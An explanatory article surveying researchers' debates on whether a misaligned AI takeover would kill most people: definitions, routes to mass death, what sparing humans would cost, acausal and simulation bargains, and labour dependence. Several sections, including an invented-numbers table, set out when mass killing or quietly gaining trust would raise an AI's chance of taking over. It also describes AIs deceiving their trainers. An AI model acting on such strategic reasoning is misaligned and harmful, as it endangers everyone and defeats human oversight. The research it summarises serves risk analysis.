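# Would a misaligned AI takeover leave most people alive? Killing, control and conflict with human factions

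## What is being asked, and what counts as a takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain effectively all power over the world, against the wishes of the people who built them. The worry is mostly about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Leading AI companies have said they want to build systems that can do anything a human can do. If such a system were misaligned, it might be able to achieve its goals by force or deception.

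The best-known prediction about a misaligned AI takeover is that it would kill everyone. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, introduces AI to general readers as an extinction threat. Two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, called their book of the same year *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some researchers who take the danger of a takeover just as seriously think this prediction is far too confident. They consider it an open question how many of the people alive at the time would survive, and whether fighting between AIs and groups of humans would raise or lower that number.

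Three claims bear on whether most people would survive a misaligned AI takeover. The first is that an AI allied with a human faction (a state, army, company or movement acting in its own interest rather than humanity's) could win a conflict. The second is that mass slaughter would not help an AI that wants lasting control. The third is that people could lose control of AI systems without losing everything at once. Nobody has observed a takeover, so all the evidence on these claims is indirect, and some of the disagreement is over definitions.

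### Takeover

Ryan Greenblatt gave a workable definition of takeover in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. He defines it as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power held by civilisation on Earth and its offshoots. The AIs must be acting egregiously against their developers' intentions and must not be under the control of any other group of humans. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

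That last condition excludes human coups, such as a general using obedient AI systems to take over the world, even though the result could be dreadful. It also excludes cases where a stolen system faithfully serves the thieves. Greenblatt also leaves out power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with humans, as long as the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. He also excludes futures in which digital successors of humans, such as emulated minds (scanned brains run as software), hold an appreciable share of the power.

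These exclusions matter for the claim about human allies. Suppose an AI and a state together defeat everyone else. If the AI answers to the state, a human faction has conquered the world. If the AI is independent but honours its promises, and the state ends up with a real share of power, then the AI does not hold effectively all of it. The outcome counts as a takeover only if the AI discards or cheats its partner. So any estimate of deaths "given a takeover" excludes the alliances that went well for the human side.

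### Death, extinction and what lies short of them

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish four outcomes: everyone is dead, most people are dead, most people are alive but powerless, or the contest is still going on.

Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if every human in the universe is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He excludes cases where humanity makes an informed choice to stop existing or to modify itself into something very inhuman. Because the window is so long, an AI that prevented all births but let everyone live out a natural life would, on a plain reading, cause extinction without killing anyone in the ordinary sense.

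The death of most people is different from extinction, even at the extreme. If 99 per cent of eight billion people died, 80 million would remain, roughly the population of Germany. Whether they could recover would depend on what the AI did next. To compare catastrophes of different sizes, forecasters use expected fatalities. They multiply the share of people who die in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then add up the results. The figure is useful, but very different risks can produce the same one. Someone who thinks a takeover is equally likely to kill everyone or no one arrives at 50 per cent, and so does someone who is sure it would kill exactly half of humanity and therefore sees no chance of extinction.

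Disempowerment here means that humans are alive but no longer have a say in what happens to the world. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* uses the term more broadly. Its author, replying to a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed that the paper could have explained the term more clearly and said it mainly meant "perpetual oppression or extinction", which includes outcomes with no survivors. Even when humans survive, their conditions could vary widely. They might live in a sealed shelter on a planet whose oceans the AI has boiled away, or they might live rather well on a small share of the world's resources, with no say over the rest.

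The fourth outcome, an unfinished contest, is not a takeover because nobody yet holds effectively all power. Rogue AI systems might control some computers or territory while governments control the rest. Loss of control comes in degrees, and a partial loss may be temporary. Many people can still die at this stage. Greenblatt's estimate includes deaths from failed attempts that come before a successful takeover. If no takeover ever follows, a failed attempt could kill a hundred million people, and those deaths would not count in an estimate conditional on takeover.

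Greenblatt counts forced alteration as death if the victims would consider it about as bad as dying, or if it turns them into extremely different people. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to be highly approving of the AI. Uploading, which means digitising a brain and running it on a computer, counts as death if it happens without consent and the person would still object after thinking it over; otherwise it counts as survival. If an AI scanned all of humanity without asking and then disposed of the bodies, the death toll could be nearly everyone or nearly no one, depending on what people would conclude on reflection. Greenblatt also notes that some fates as bad as death, or worse, would not be counted as deaths.

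Soares counts survival differently from Greenblatt. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) and the comments beneath it, he says that he does not count it as survival if an AI replaces humanity with an optimised facsimile. He finds it plausible that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he groups this with other "exotic afterlives" and sees no need to mention them every time he warns that people will die. Under Greenblatt's rules, some of those stored people might well count as alive. The two therefore disagree partly about what counts as survival, but also about what is likely to happen. Soares gives a low probability to a future in which humanity carries on, confined to the solar system with its technology held down.

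### Why an AI might seek power

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the usual argument in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He deliberately uses "aim" in a minimal sense. The chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate in that it calculated which moves led there and chose them, which required no feelings about winning. Likewise, a capable AI assistant told to buy a great television at a great price could resort to deception or hacking because they are ways to get it.

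The problem starts in training, where developers reward the answers they judge to be good and sometimes judge wrongly. A system that has learned to give whatever answer the judge will believe does as well as an honest system when the judge is right, and better when the judge is mistaken, so training favours it. Karnofsky argues that, more generally, this kind of training is likely to produce aims that nobody intended. Avoiding being switched off and controlling the world would help a system achieve almost any ambitious aim.

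Karnofsky assumes that developers keep using trial-and-error methods and take no specific countermeasures, so his argument describes what would happen by default and is not a forecast. The argument is about control and doesn't require anyone to die, so a separate argument has to connect an AI's wish for control with what happens to the people it controls.

### Slightly stronger, or decisively stronger

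The conclusion of that separate argument depends on how strong the AI is. An AI slightly stronger than its human opponents would probably beat them, but it could lose if they united, cut its power supply or got help from another AI. An AI with a decisive advantage could defeat all its opponents together, whatever they did.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in a comment under Soares's post that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to prevail. It might carry out threats to make people back down, or lack a reliable way to make humans harmless without killing them. He thinks this motive is negligible for a very powerful AI. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion. Greenblatt also thinks that the less powerful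 the AIs are, the more people are likely to die in the takeover itself.

An AI far stronger than humanity may still have a rival of similar strength. Christiano thinks that conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Moving a few days faster gains a whole society almost nothing, but it can win one competing AI a much larger share of everything, and humans may be in the way. Soares replied that he does not expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that they disagree about how hard it is for a single AI to gain an advantage so decisive that any such conflict is short. This crux is more about how AI development will go than about anyone's motives.

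The three claims do not all fit the same kind of AI. Human allies matter to an AI that could lose without them, and a gradual loss of control also suggests that neither side has won yet. The claim that mass killing is pointless is easiest to defend for an AI with a decisive advantage, which has little to fear from humans but also little need for their help. Anyone who holds all three claims has to show that killing is a bad strategy for the weaker AI too, which is harder.

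### Three routes to mass death

Greenblatt groups the ways a takeover could kill people into three categories. The first is killing to win or keep power. The AIs might have a better chance of taking over if many people die, or they might hold most but not all of the power and exterminate people who still pose some threat. He includes failed takeover attempts in this category. The more separate rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from something like a pandemic.

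The second route is industrial expansion, which could kill people without any hostility. AIs in control of the world would probably build factories, power plants and mines very fast, and this could make the Earth uninhabitable. They might boil the oceans with waste heat, or take the biosphere apart for energy and material. Greenblatt thinks that if the AIs had no reason to keep humans alive, everyone would die, most likely in this way.

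An AI might also actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in the material AI systems learn from, so a misaligned system could end up with strong and peculiar preferences about them. Some other party might also find it useful to harm humans as a threat. Greenblatt considers all this unlikely but not negligible.

The routes are worth separating because different things would block them. If an AI cared about humans just enough to give up perhaps a billionth of its resources for them, that could be enough to prevent deaths from industrial expansion. Such slight care would do little to restrain an AI that needs to kill to win, or one that wants people dead. Greenblatt thinks preventing those deaths would require human survival to be one of the AI's major concerns. The routes also differ in timing. An AI would kill for advantage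 during the struggle or soon after it, while industrial expansion could kill people later, even if the takeover itself killed almost no one.

### Whether the answer matters

Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people. But he writes that, on typical worldviews, it makes little practical difference whether one expects a takeover to kill 25 or 90 per cent of people, or whether extinction is 10 or 90 per cent likely, because humans would lose control of the future in any case and that future would probably be much worse. Christiano similarly argues in his comment that the probability of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

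Another commenter under Soares's post objected strongly to treating the point as secondary, writing that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that claiming a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, if that is false, frightens people into a cause they might otherwise rank lower. Climate activists, by comparison, should not claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill all of humanity. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said his post explains only why an AI wholly indifferent to humans would kill them, and that he has not thought hard about the various ways of half-surviving because he cares mainly about the long-run future of the universe. He also doubted that people would keep their professed priorities after reflection.

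The commenter has the stronger argument. A prediction that "everyone dies" is a factual claim, and its accuracy does not depend on whether the speaker would act differently if it were wrong. Greenblatt is probably right about the largest decision, since a takeover would be well worth preventing almost regardless of how many people it killed. But he mentions in passing that some measures that fail to prevent a takeover in the long run could still reduce deaths from failed attempts along the way. A government deciding how much to spend on defences against engineered pandemics would want to know how many of the expected deaths would come from such pandemics.

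## What it would cost an AI to leave people alive, and why it might pay

If misaligned AIs already held all the power, they would no longer need to kill anyone to win. Whether people lived would then depend on what the AIs would gain by killing them, and on whether anything made the AIs willing to give up that gain.

### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and could achieve its goals better with more resources. He argues that it would kill everyone, without hostility, because living things are useful material. He recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day. An AI that burned the biosphere could think, build or launch space probes a little sooner, and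 so reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range.

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere. The Sun holds far more, but the AI would have no reason to choose between them as long as the biosphere yields more energy than the AI spends on collecting it. Taking the Sun's energy would be enough to kill everyone, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of machines that captures a star's light. A commenter calculated that Mercury, Venus and Mars contain enough matter to cover the Sun, so the AI could build the sphere without digging up the Earth.

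Soares also thinks the AI would want to remove potential competitors. People who have just built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might build another, and he expects that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. This seems to be the weakest part of his case. One commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with that person's body. Another pointed out that the AI could destroy human technology instead, since eight billion people without computers wouldn't build a rival any time soon. But this might also kill most people, because they depend on global supply chains for food.

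Christiano, in his reply to Soares, called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error. He thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth, which would wreck the climate, are a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. Greenblatt, too, expects industrial expansion to kill everyone if the AIs are wholly indifferent.

The disagreement is therefore about how likely an AI is to be totally indifferent to people. Soares compares humans with horses, whose numbers collapsed after the invention of the car. Some horses remain because people enjoy having them around, and an AI that enjoyed having humans around would spare them too. But he thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of making it pursue what its developers intend.

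### The price of a delay

How much an AI would need to care about people to spare them depends on what it would give up by doing so, which Christiano complained that Soares had not estimated. Christiano guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay, because an AI that keeps the Earth livable has to hold back its industry for a while. He guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

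Time matters to a patient AI because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Nothing sent from here, even at the speed of light, can ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything within it the affectable universe, which contains less than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) describes the same boundary, the event horizon, and notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it.

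Each year of waiting takes one light year off the radius of the reachable universe, measured in today's distances. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about three times one in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) gives a rounded figure of one part in five billion. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) reports Ord's estimate that the loss is about three galaxies a year. Together, Ord's two figures imply that about 15 billion galaxies are still within reach.

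A month's delay would therefore lose the AI about one part in 60 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy. It could wait nearly five years before losing a billionth, which leaves plenty of room for Greenblatt's estimate. If it would give up only a trillionth, the low end of Christiano's range, it could wait just under two days. Christiano thinks that on MIRI's view of how fast AI would progress, the delay would be hours or days rather than months. If so, people who expect the fastest growth should also expect the AI to lose the least by sparing humanity.

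The calculation relies on the standard model of cosmology. Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on this model and that the limits would change if the universe's expansion stopped accelerating. The calculation also assumes that there are no alien civilisations. If some are expanding towards us, each year of delay would let them take territory the AI could have taken. Matolcsi argues that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would already have arrived. On that basis, he puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than about one part in a hundred million, some fifty times the loss in an empty universe. At that rate, the AI would lose more than a billionth by waiting a year, but still less than a billionth by waiting a month.

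### A living planet, shelters or uploads

An AI could keep people alive without keeping the Earth as it is. According to Greenblatt, preserving the planet would require the AI to do more of its early building in space. A commenter thought this might be a serious sacrifice, since starting with the Moon and then Mercury would be slower than using the Earth's own material. Greenblatt replied that it should delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one.

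Shelters would be quicker. In Greenblatt's account, the AI expands at full speed until it has enough industry to build them, then slows down where necessary so that heat or pollution doesn't kill people while it moves them in, and then finishes expanding. Greenblatt first suggested that uploading everyone might take only a trillionth of resources, far less than keeping bodies alive. When commenters pressed him, he said uploading and sheltering people seemed to involve comparable delays, because the AI would still have to round people up and scan them before they died. The table converts his delays into resources, using Ord's rate of loss.

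| What survives | Estimated delay | Share of reachable resources lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | Under 3 years, probably under 1 | Under 1 in 1.7 billion, probably under 1 in 5 billion | Under 9, probably under 3 |
| People in shelters | Under 1 year, probably under 1 month | Under 1 in 5 billion, probably under 1 in 60 billion | Under 3, probably under a quarter |
| People as uploads | Just under 2 days at first; later, similar to shelters | 1 in a trillion at first; later, similar to shelters | About 0.015 at first; later, similar to shelters |

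Keeping people alive afterwards would take almost none of an AI's resources. Greenblatt says an AI could eventually give humans an entire star using far less than 10⁻²⁰ of its resources, provided it is patient and doesn't prefer matter close to the Earth.

The share of its resources an AI is willing to give up therefore matters, even when all the shares sound negligible. An AI willing to give up a billionth could probably do any of the three. With only a trillionth, it could wait less than two days, which is probably too short to shelter or scan eight billion people unless its industry grows astonishingly fast. One commenter noted that the AI would also have to give up more if it cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as about humans, since it would then have whole ecosystems to protect. Greenblatt accepted the point, though he thinks it fairly natural for an AI to care more about what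 humans want.

### From caring slightly to paying

An AI might not spare people even if doing so took very little of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. He compares asking an AI to leave a gap in its Dyson sphere to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. Christiano draws the opposite lesson from human behaviour. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

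Both observations are true, because people can care a little about something in different ways. Three of these ways lead to very different results for an AI that can reach 15 billion galaxies and would lose a quarter of a galaxy by waiting a month.

An AI with a fixed-share preference sets aside a constant fraction of whatever it owns for humans. If the fraction is a billionth, it sets aside 15 galaxies, sixty times what it would lose from a month's delay. If the reachable universe turned out to be a thousand times larger, both amounts would grow a thousandfold, and the AI would still let people live. How much it owns doesn't matter, because it accepts the delay whenever the fraction it sets aside is greater than the fraction it would lose.

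An AI that weighs absolute amounts spares people only if the value it places on human survival, v, is greater than what it would lose by sparing them, d × W. Suppose it values humanity as highly as everything it could do with a million stars. If letting people live would mean losing a quarter of a galaxy like ours, or about 25 billion stars, it lets them die. The more resources such an AI expects to gain, the less likely it is to spare people. One commenter under Greenblatt's notes made a similar comparison for one person, estimating that the matter needed to keep someone in minimal comfort could instead perform about 10³⁹ computer operations every second, as many as all of today's computers would perform in roughly three billion years.

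A ranking preference is worse still for humans, because the AI puts each block of matter to whatever use it ranks highest. Humans may be high on its list, but if something else always comes first, they get nothing, however few resources they need. Another commenter gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than keeping 1 per cent of the pantry for apples. An AI like this might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but it never faces that choice, because the universe without humans always contains slightly more of whatever the AI likes best.

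Of the three, only the fixed-share preference reliably saves people. The commenter with the peaches accused Greenblatt of building it in without saying so, by assuming either that the AI's other projects bring diminishing returns or that the AI likes variety. Greenblatt denied assuming either. By slight care he means being willing to spend between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He would call the peaches-and-apples case a slight preference, and he agreed that an AI concerned purely with the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans alive. But he argued that people often aren't like that. Even those with fairly utilitarian views, who judge actions by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

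The commenter conceded that this describes some people but thought it a bad fit for AI agents trained by rewards. Another critic called it human insensitivity to scale, and thought a superintelligence particularly unlikely to have it because the same habit, applied generally, would damage many of its other abilities. Greenblatt answered that it is far from obvious that advanced minds would all value resources in direct proportion to their quantity. His position is coherent but more demanding than it sounds, because a tiny amount of care is enough only if that care has a particular structure. His main evidence that this structure is natural is that humans have it.

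An AI might also spare people without caring about them. A commenter under Soares's post suggested that an AI whose values came from human culture might respect the boundaries of beings who already exist, including humans it would have had no wish to create. As with a fixed share, whether the AI followed such a rule would depend little on its wealth.

Even a fixed share of an AI's resources could go to something other than keeping people alive. An AI with a faint wish to do something good with the Earth might restore its ecosystems, or maximise obedience to the law, and kill everyone in the process. Greenblatt replied that the AI could do something destructive with the planet and still keep people alive using few resources. This addresses wishes about the planet, but not another commenter's suggestion that an AI fond of humans might settle for an imitation of them, as a child who wants a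 pet may accept a plush toy.

### Impatience, races and things that never get done

Greenblatt lists three situations in which an AI might in theory care enough to spare people, but they would die anyway. In one, the AI is impatient, so it would lose far more than one part in a million of what it hopes for by waiting a month. Even slight impatience is enough. An AI that values anything a year away 1 per cent less than the same thing today would lose about one part in 1,200 by waiting a month, some 50 million times what a perfectly patient AI would lose.

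Greenblatt replies that impatience also makes a takeover less likely, because impatient AIs have less to gain from rewards far in the future and more reason to accept a deal from humans now. This is persuasive for very impatient AIs, but an AI with a 1 per cent annual discount rate could spend five years on a takeover and still keep about 95 per cent of the value. That AI would be patient enough to take over, yet the delay from sparing people would lose it far more than a billionth of the value.

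In the kind of AI race Christiano worries about, a delay by one AI benefits its competitors. Suppose, for illustration, that two AIs have equal industries that double in size every month. If one pauses for a month to shelter people, its rival ends the month twice as large, and the share of the AI that paused falls from a half to a third. The two AIs could avoid this by agreeing to pause together or by sharing the burden. Greenblatt's exception applies when they can't coordinate. A single reluctant AI would also find it hard to prevent the expansion. If some of the powerful AIs want to grow fast, they will, unless the others fight them or reach an agreement.

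The remaining possibility is that the AI never gets round to sparing people. Human organisations are very bad at pursuing extremely small, cheap priorities unrelated to their main business, because every task has overheads. This may be the best explanation of why Arnault wouldn't send the $77. Greenblatt thinks a vast AI-run industrial expansion might be better placed to handle small tasks, and he considers such neglect plausible but unlikely. A commenter argued that the risk is greater if the AI has to carry out a plan with many steps. If it decides in a single step what to do with a galaxy, a slight fondness for the Earth gives the Earth some chance of surviving. In a longer plan, it could switch to something it prefers at each step, which lowers that chance.

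### Payment by others

An AI that cares nothing for humans might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. Greenblatt gives this slightly more weight than the AI's own kindness. In the simplest version, the AI may meet an alien civilisation as it spreads through space. If some of the aliens would reward it for having kept humans alive, an AI that foresees this has a reason to spare some.

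In other versions, the two sides never meet. A civilisation too far away ever to exchange messages with the Earth might have kept control of its own AI and want other species to survive theirs. The AI here might want paperclips, the stock example of an arbitrary goal. Each side can work out by reasoning alone that agents like the other probably exist and how they would decide. The distant civilisation makes some paperclips if it predicts that AIs in the Earth's position spare their makers. The AI here spares people because it expects agents that reason this way to be rewarded in paperclips somewhere. This is called acausal trade, because nothing passes between the two parties. A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, holds that in a big enough universe an agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are cooperating too.

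Christiano thinks such arguments are quite strong when sparing people would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources, because humans care intensely about their own survival and those who kept control of their AI would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to secure human survival elsewhere. Soares wrote that evidential cooperation had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. A commenter who sided with him said that people rely on helpful aliens when they have run out of hope of solving the problem itself.

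Greenblatt points out that a tiny fraction of civilisations spending a modest amount would be enough, even if most had better uses for their resources. But the AI has to care about at least one of these kinds of compensation, which he doesn't take for granted. It also has to think all this through before its industry makes the Earth uninhabitable. He finds it plausible that an AI would be clever enough to do that, though a takeover that itself requires killing people would complicate matters.

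### Can simulations buy mercy?

Soares had attacked hopes of this kind in an essay on decision theory, arguing that an AI cooperates only when cooperation gets it more of what it wants. Humans who launch an AI they don't understand can't tell a faithful one from a treacherous one, so they would have launched it either way, and it gains nothing by rewarding them afterwards. Matolcsi wrote his essay as a reply. He thinks Soares refuted the weak versions of the idea but not the strongest one. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

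He proposes that humans who build an aligned superintelligence and settle much of the universe would run many simulations of societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations would be convincing enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over its world. When a misaligned AI takes over inside a simulation, the humans watch what it does. To earn the reward, it has to prevent other dangerous AIs, leave people unharmed and alter its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it complies, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, but otherwise it can expect at most a server to run on.

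A misaligned AI that takes over the real world doesn't know that its world is real. If the probability that it is in one of these simulations is q, sparing people loses it one planet with probability 1 − q and gains it ten with probability q. The deal is worth taking if q is above one in eleven, about 9 per cent. The AI may later become sure that it was in the real world, but by then it has already changed its own code. Its main loss may come from delay rather than from giving up a planet, and Matolcsi accepts that losing three galaxies a year far outweighs gaining ten planets. He would raise the reward to match, and believes that enough people would give up a ten-millionth of their future resources to provide it.

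Many of Soares's objections don't apply to this version. He argued that humans can't fool a superintelligence with today's technology, but Matolcsi relies on their far more advanced descendants. Soares also said that humans couldn't get half the universe by offering less than half in return, but Matolcsi asks for one planet and offers ten. Those ten would come from worlds where alignment succeeded, so the humans wouldn't be offering the AI resources it gave them. A sensible AI might ignore threats on principle, but Matolcsi argues that the offer isn't a threat because most AIs would be glad to receive it.

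Soares raises better objections in the comments. He suggests that the outcome might already be close to settled, so that very few versions of the present lead to success. If success required 75 separate quantum events to go the right way, each with even odds, only one branch of history in about 4 × 10²² would succeed. The reachable universe has something like 10²¹ stars, so even if the successful humans gave up everything, they couldn't give one star for each failed branch. Matolcsi replies that the successful humans don't have to descend from exactly our present. Any civilisation roughly like ours might make the same offer, including one whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago. Soares also doubts that humans who had succeeded would want to use their wealth this way. Matolcsi says that he would, and that a small number of like-minded people would be enough.

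One reader of the essay objected that Matolcsi's pledge is like a child's promise to spend all his future money on comic books, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of it. Another reader noted that AIs can run simulations too. An AI that has won could simulate young AIs whose ruthlessness goes unpunished, to reassure its own younger self that ruthlessness is safe. If humanity had only a small chance of winning, the AIs would own most of the resources across all the possible outcomes and could put more of them into simulations than humans could. The reader concluded that humanity could expect a share roughly in proportion to its original chance of winning, but had no idea whether that would be enough for an hour of survival or a billion years.

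Matolcsi presents his argument as a strong case against putting the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80 per cent. He shows that decision theory doesn't rule such bargains out. But the bargain works only if the AI takes the possibility of a simulation seriously, guesses that the simulators reward mercy rather than something else, and has goals that decent people would be willing to spend resources on. Matolcsi admits that each of these conditions could fail, and it would be rash to put much weight on all of them holding at once.

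### Buyers who would prefer copies

Even aliens willing to trade for humans might not want living ones. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that some aliens who care about humanity would rather have a pristine stored copy than a population that had spent millions of years developing in poor conditions. Others might only be curious about humans, and a copy would satisfy them. Stored copies also help because the AI won't know which aliens exist or what they will offer when it decides what to do with people. It can later sell to buyers who want to keep humans or study them, and it can rebuild the solar system for a buyer who wants the original. It loses only the buyers who insist that human lives were never interrupted.

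Greenblatt replied that it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that humans consider about as bad as death. He expects much of the demand to come from buyers who want to respect people's own wishes. Such buyers could easily offer enough to keep people physically alive, since that takes few more resources than uploading them. He agreed that a copy nobody ever runs counts as a death, but running at least some of the copies would take so few resources that he expects it to happen if anyone has any motive at all. The commenter wasn't convinced that aliens would see human wishes the way humans do, and suggested that they might regard humans more as humans regard trees, which a person can want to help without asking their opinion.

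As one possible buyer, Matolcsi says he would give ten planets for people left alone on Earth but only two for uploads running in a virtual world, and those only if the uploads had experiences like those of living people. If most buyers share his preferences, an AI would get more in trade for leaving people alone than for uploading them. But his preferences may not be typical, because he is human and has friends on Earth. An AI unsure what its buyers want has good reason to scan everyone. Whether anyone survives that depends on whether the AI runs the copies and whether a running copy counts as the same person.

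Buyers have even less influence over what happens before the AI has won. Matolcsi would deduct planets in proportion to the number of people killed during a takeover, but he concedes that this would hardly restrain an AI that could improve its chance of gaining the whole universe by using weapons of mass destruction.

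## Whether mass killing would help an AI win and keep control

An AI that has not yet won, or has won only narrowly, has a reason to kill people even if it gains no resources by doing so, because they might still stop it. But the attack may fail, and survivors may fight back harder than they otherwise would have. The AI would also lose human allies and the people who run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. Mass killing helps the AI only if removing opponents raises its chance of winning and keeping power by more than these risks and losses lower it. Greenblatt thinks the balance is unclear enough that a takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody.

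### An example with invented numbers

Take a weak AI that nobody has yet recognised as hostile. If it keeps quiet and goes on gathering influence, suppose it has a 40 per cent chance of eventually taking over. It could instead launch an attack that has a 50 per cent chance of killing most people before they can respond. If the attack works, there is a 60 per cent chance that the AI's industry survives the loss of so many workers and allies, and then an 85 per cent chance that the AI defeats whoever is left. If the attack fails, people start shutting the AI down, and its chance of winning falls to 2 per cent. Its overall chance of winning by mass killing is therefore:

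0.5 × 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.265

That is 26.5 per cent, so the AI does much better by waiting. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. In the second and third rows, robots do all the work, so industry is certain to survive. In the fourth row, people have discovered the AI, which cuts its chance of winning quietly to 10 per cent and the chance that its attack works to 25 per cent.

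| The AI's situation (all numbers invented) | Chance of winning without mass killing | Chance with mass killing |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, undetected, needs human workers | 40% | 26.5% |
| Weak, undetected, has robots | 40% | 43.5% |
| Has robots, which also make waiting safer | 60% | 43.5% |
| Weak, discovered, needs human workers | 10% | 14% |
| Dominant, with everyone under guard | 99.9999999% | At most 100% |

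Robots that would let an AI survive a mass killing would also make it stronger, and a stronger AI has better prospects if it waits. So having robots doesn't by itself make killing worthwhile. But an AI that has been discovered should attack even though it will probably lose, because its other option is worse.

Killing everyone would raise the dominant AI's chance of keeping control by at most one in a billion. An AI completely indifferent to people might kill them even for that gain, but it wouldn't if it were willing to give up somewhat more than a billionth of its resources to keep them alive.

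### Gaining power quietly

Greenblatt argues that an AI can often do better by building up control over time. He thinks that killing people at the end of AI 2027, a published takeover scenario, made almost no difference to the AI's prospects, and that killing them earlier would have made the outcome less predictable and risked a stronger response. His argument is plausible for any AI that people still trust, because they would keep buying it more computers and giving it more access, and a mass attack would end that.

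Greenblatt also asks how much an AI would gain by killing 90 per cent of people rather than 30 per cent. That depends on who could threaten it. Few people can launch a missile or train a rival AI, and those who can depend on large organisations that might collapse long before 90 per cent of people were dead. If so, the nearly five billion extra deaths would gain the AI very little. This is a stronger reason for an AI not to start a massacre than to stop one partway. The first deaths are enough to provoke a response, and once an AI has killed 30 per cent of humanity, the survivors have every reason to destroy it, so it may see little point in stopping.

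Greenblatt is somewhat reassured that human coups tend to kill few people, but commenters replied that coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI might not.

### People as a workforce

An AI might spare people because it still needs them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed that forecasters should track when AI becomes self-sufficient, meaning that AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build data centres to house the chips. If AIs killed everyone before they could do all this, they would eventually stop running too.

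An AI that depends on human labour may need only a small fraction of the world's population. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. Even 80 million would be only 1 per cent of humanity. Dependence on labour therefore gives an AI a strong reason not to kill everyone, but a much weaker reason not to kill most people.

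It still offers more protection than the 1 per cent figure suggests. Those workers need food, medicine and transport, which other people provide. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, points out that they also have to be in the right places. If a mine in Chile produces something essential, someone has to be at that mine. Many of the workers also know things that no manual contains. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. An attack that killed 90 per cent of people at random would kill about nine in ten of these specialists.

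This protection could weaken well before robots replace everyone. Cotra suggests that AIs could do without specialists by directing unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee agrees this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can do at a reasonable cost, although he hopes people would refuse to work that way. He still thinks it would take tens of millions of people, whereas Cotra thinks a few thousand might eventually be enough, alongside millions of robots. She says an AI that needed so few could rely on people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides.

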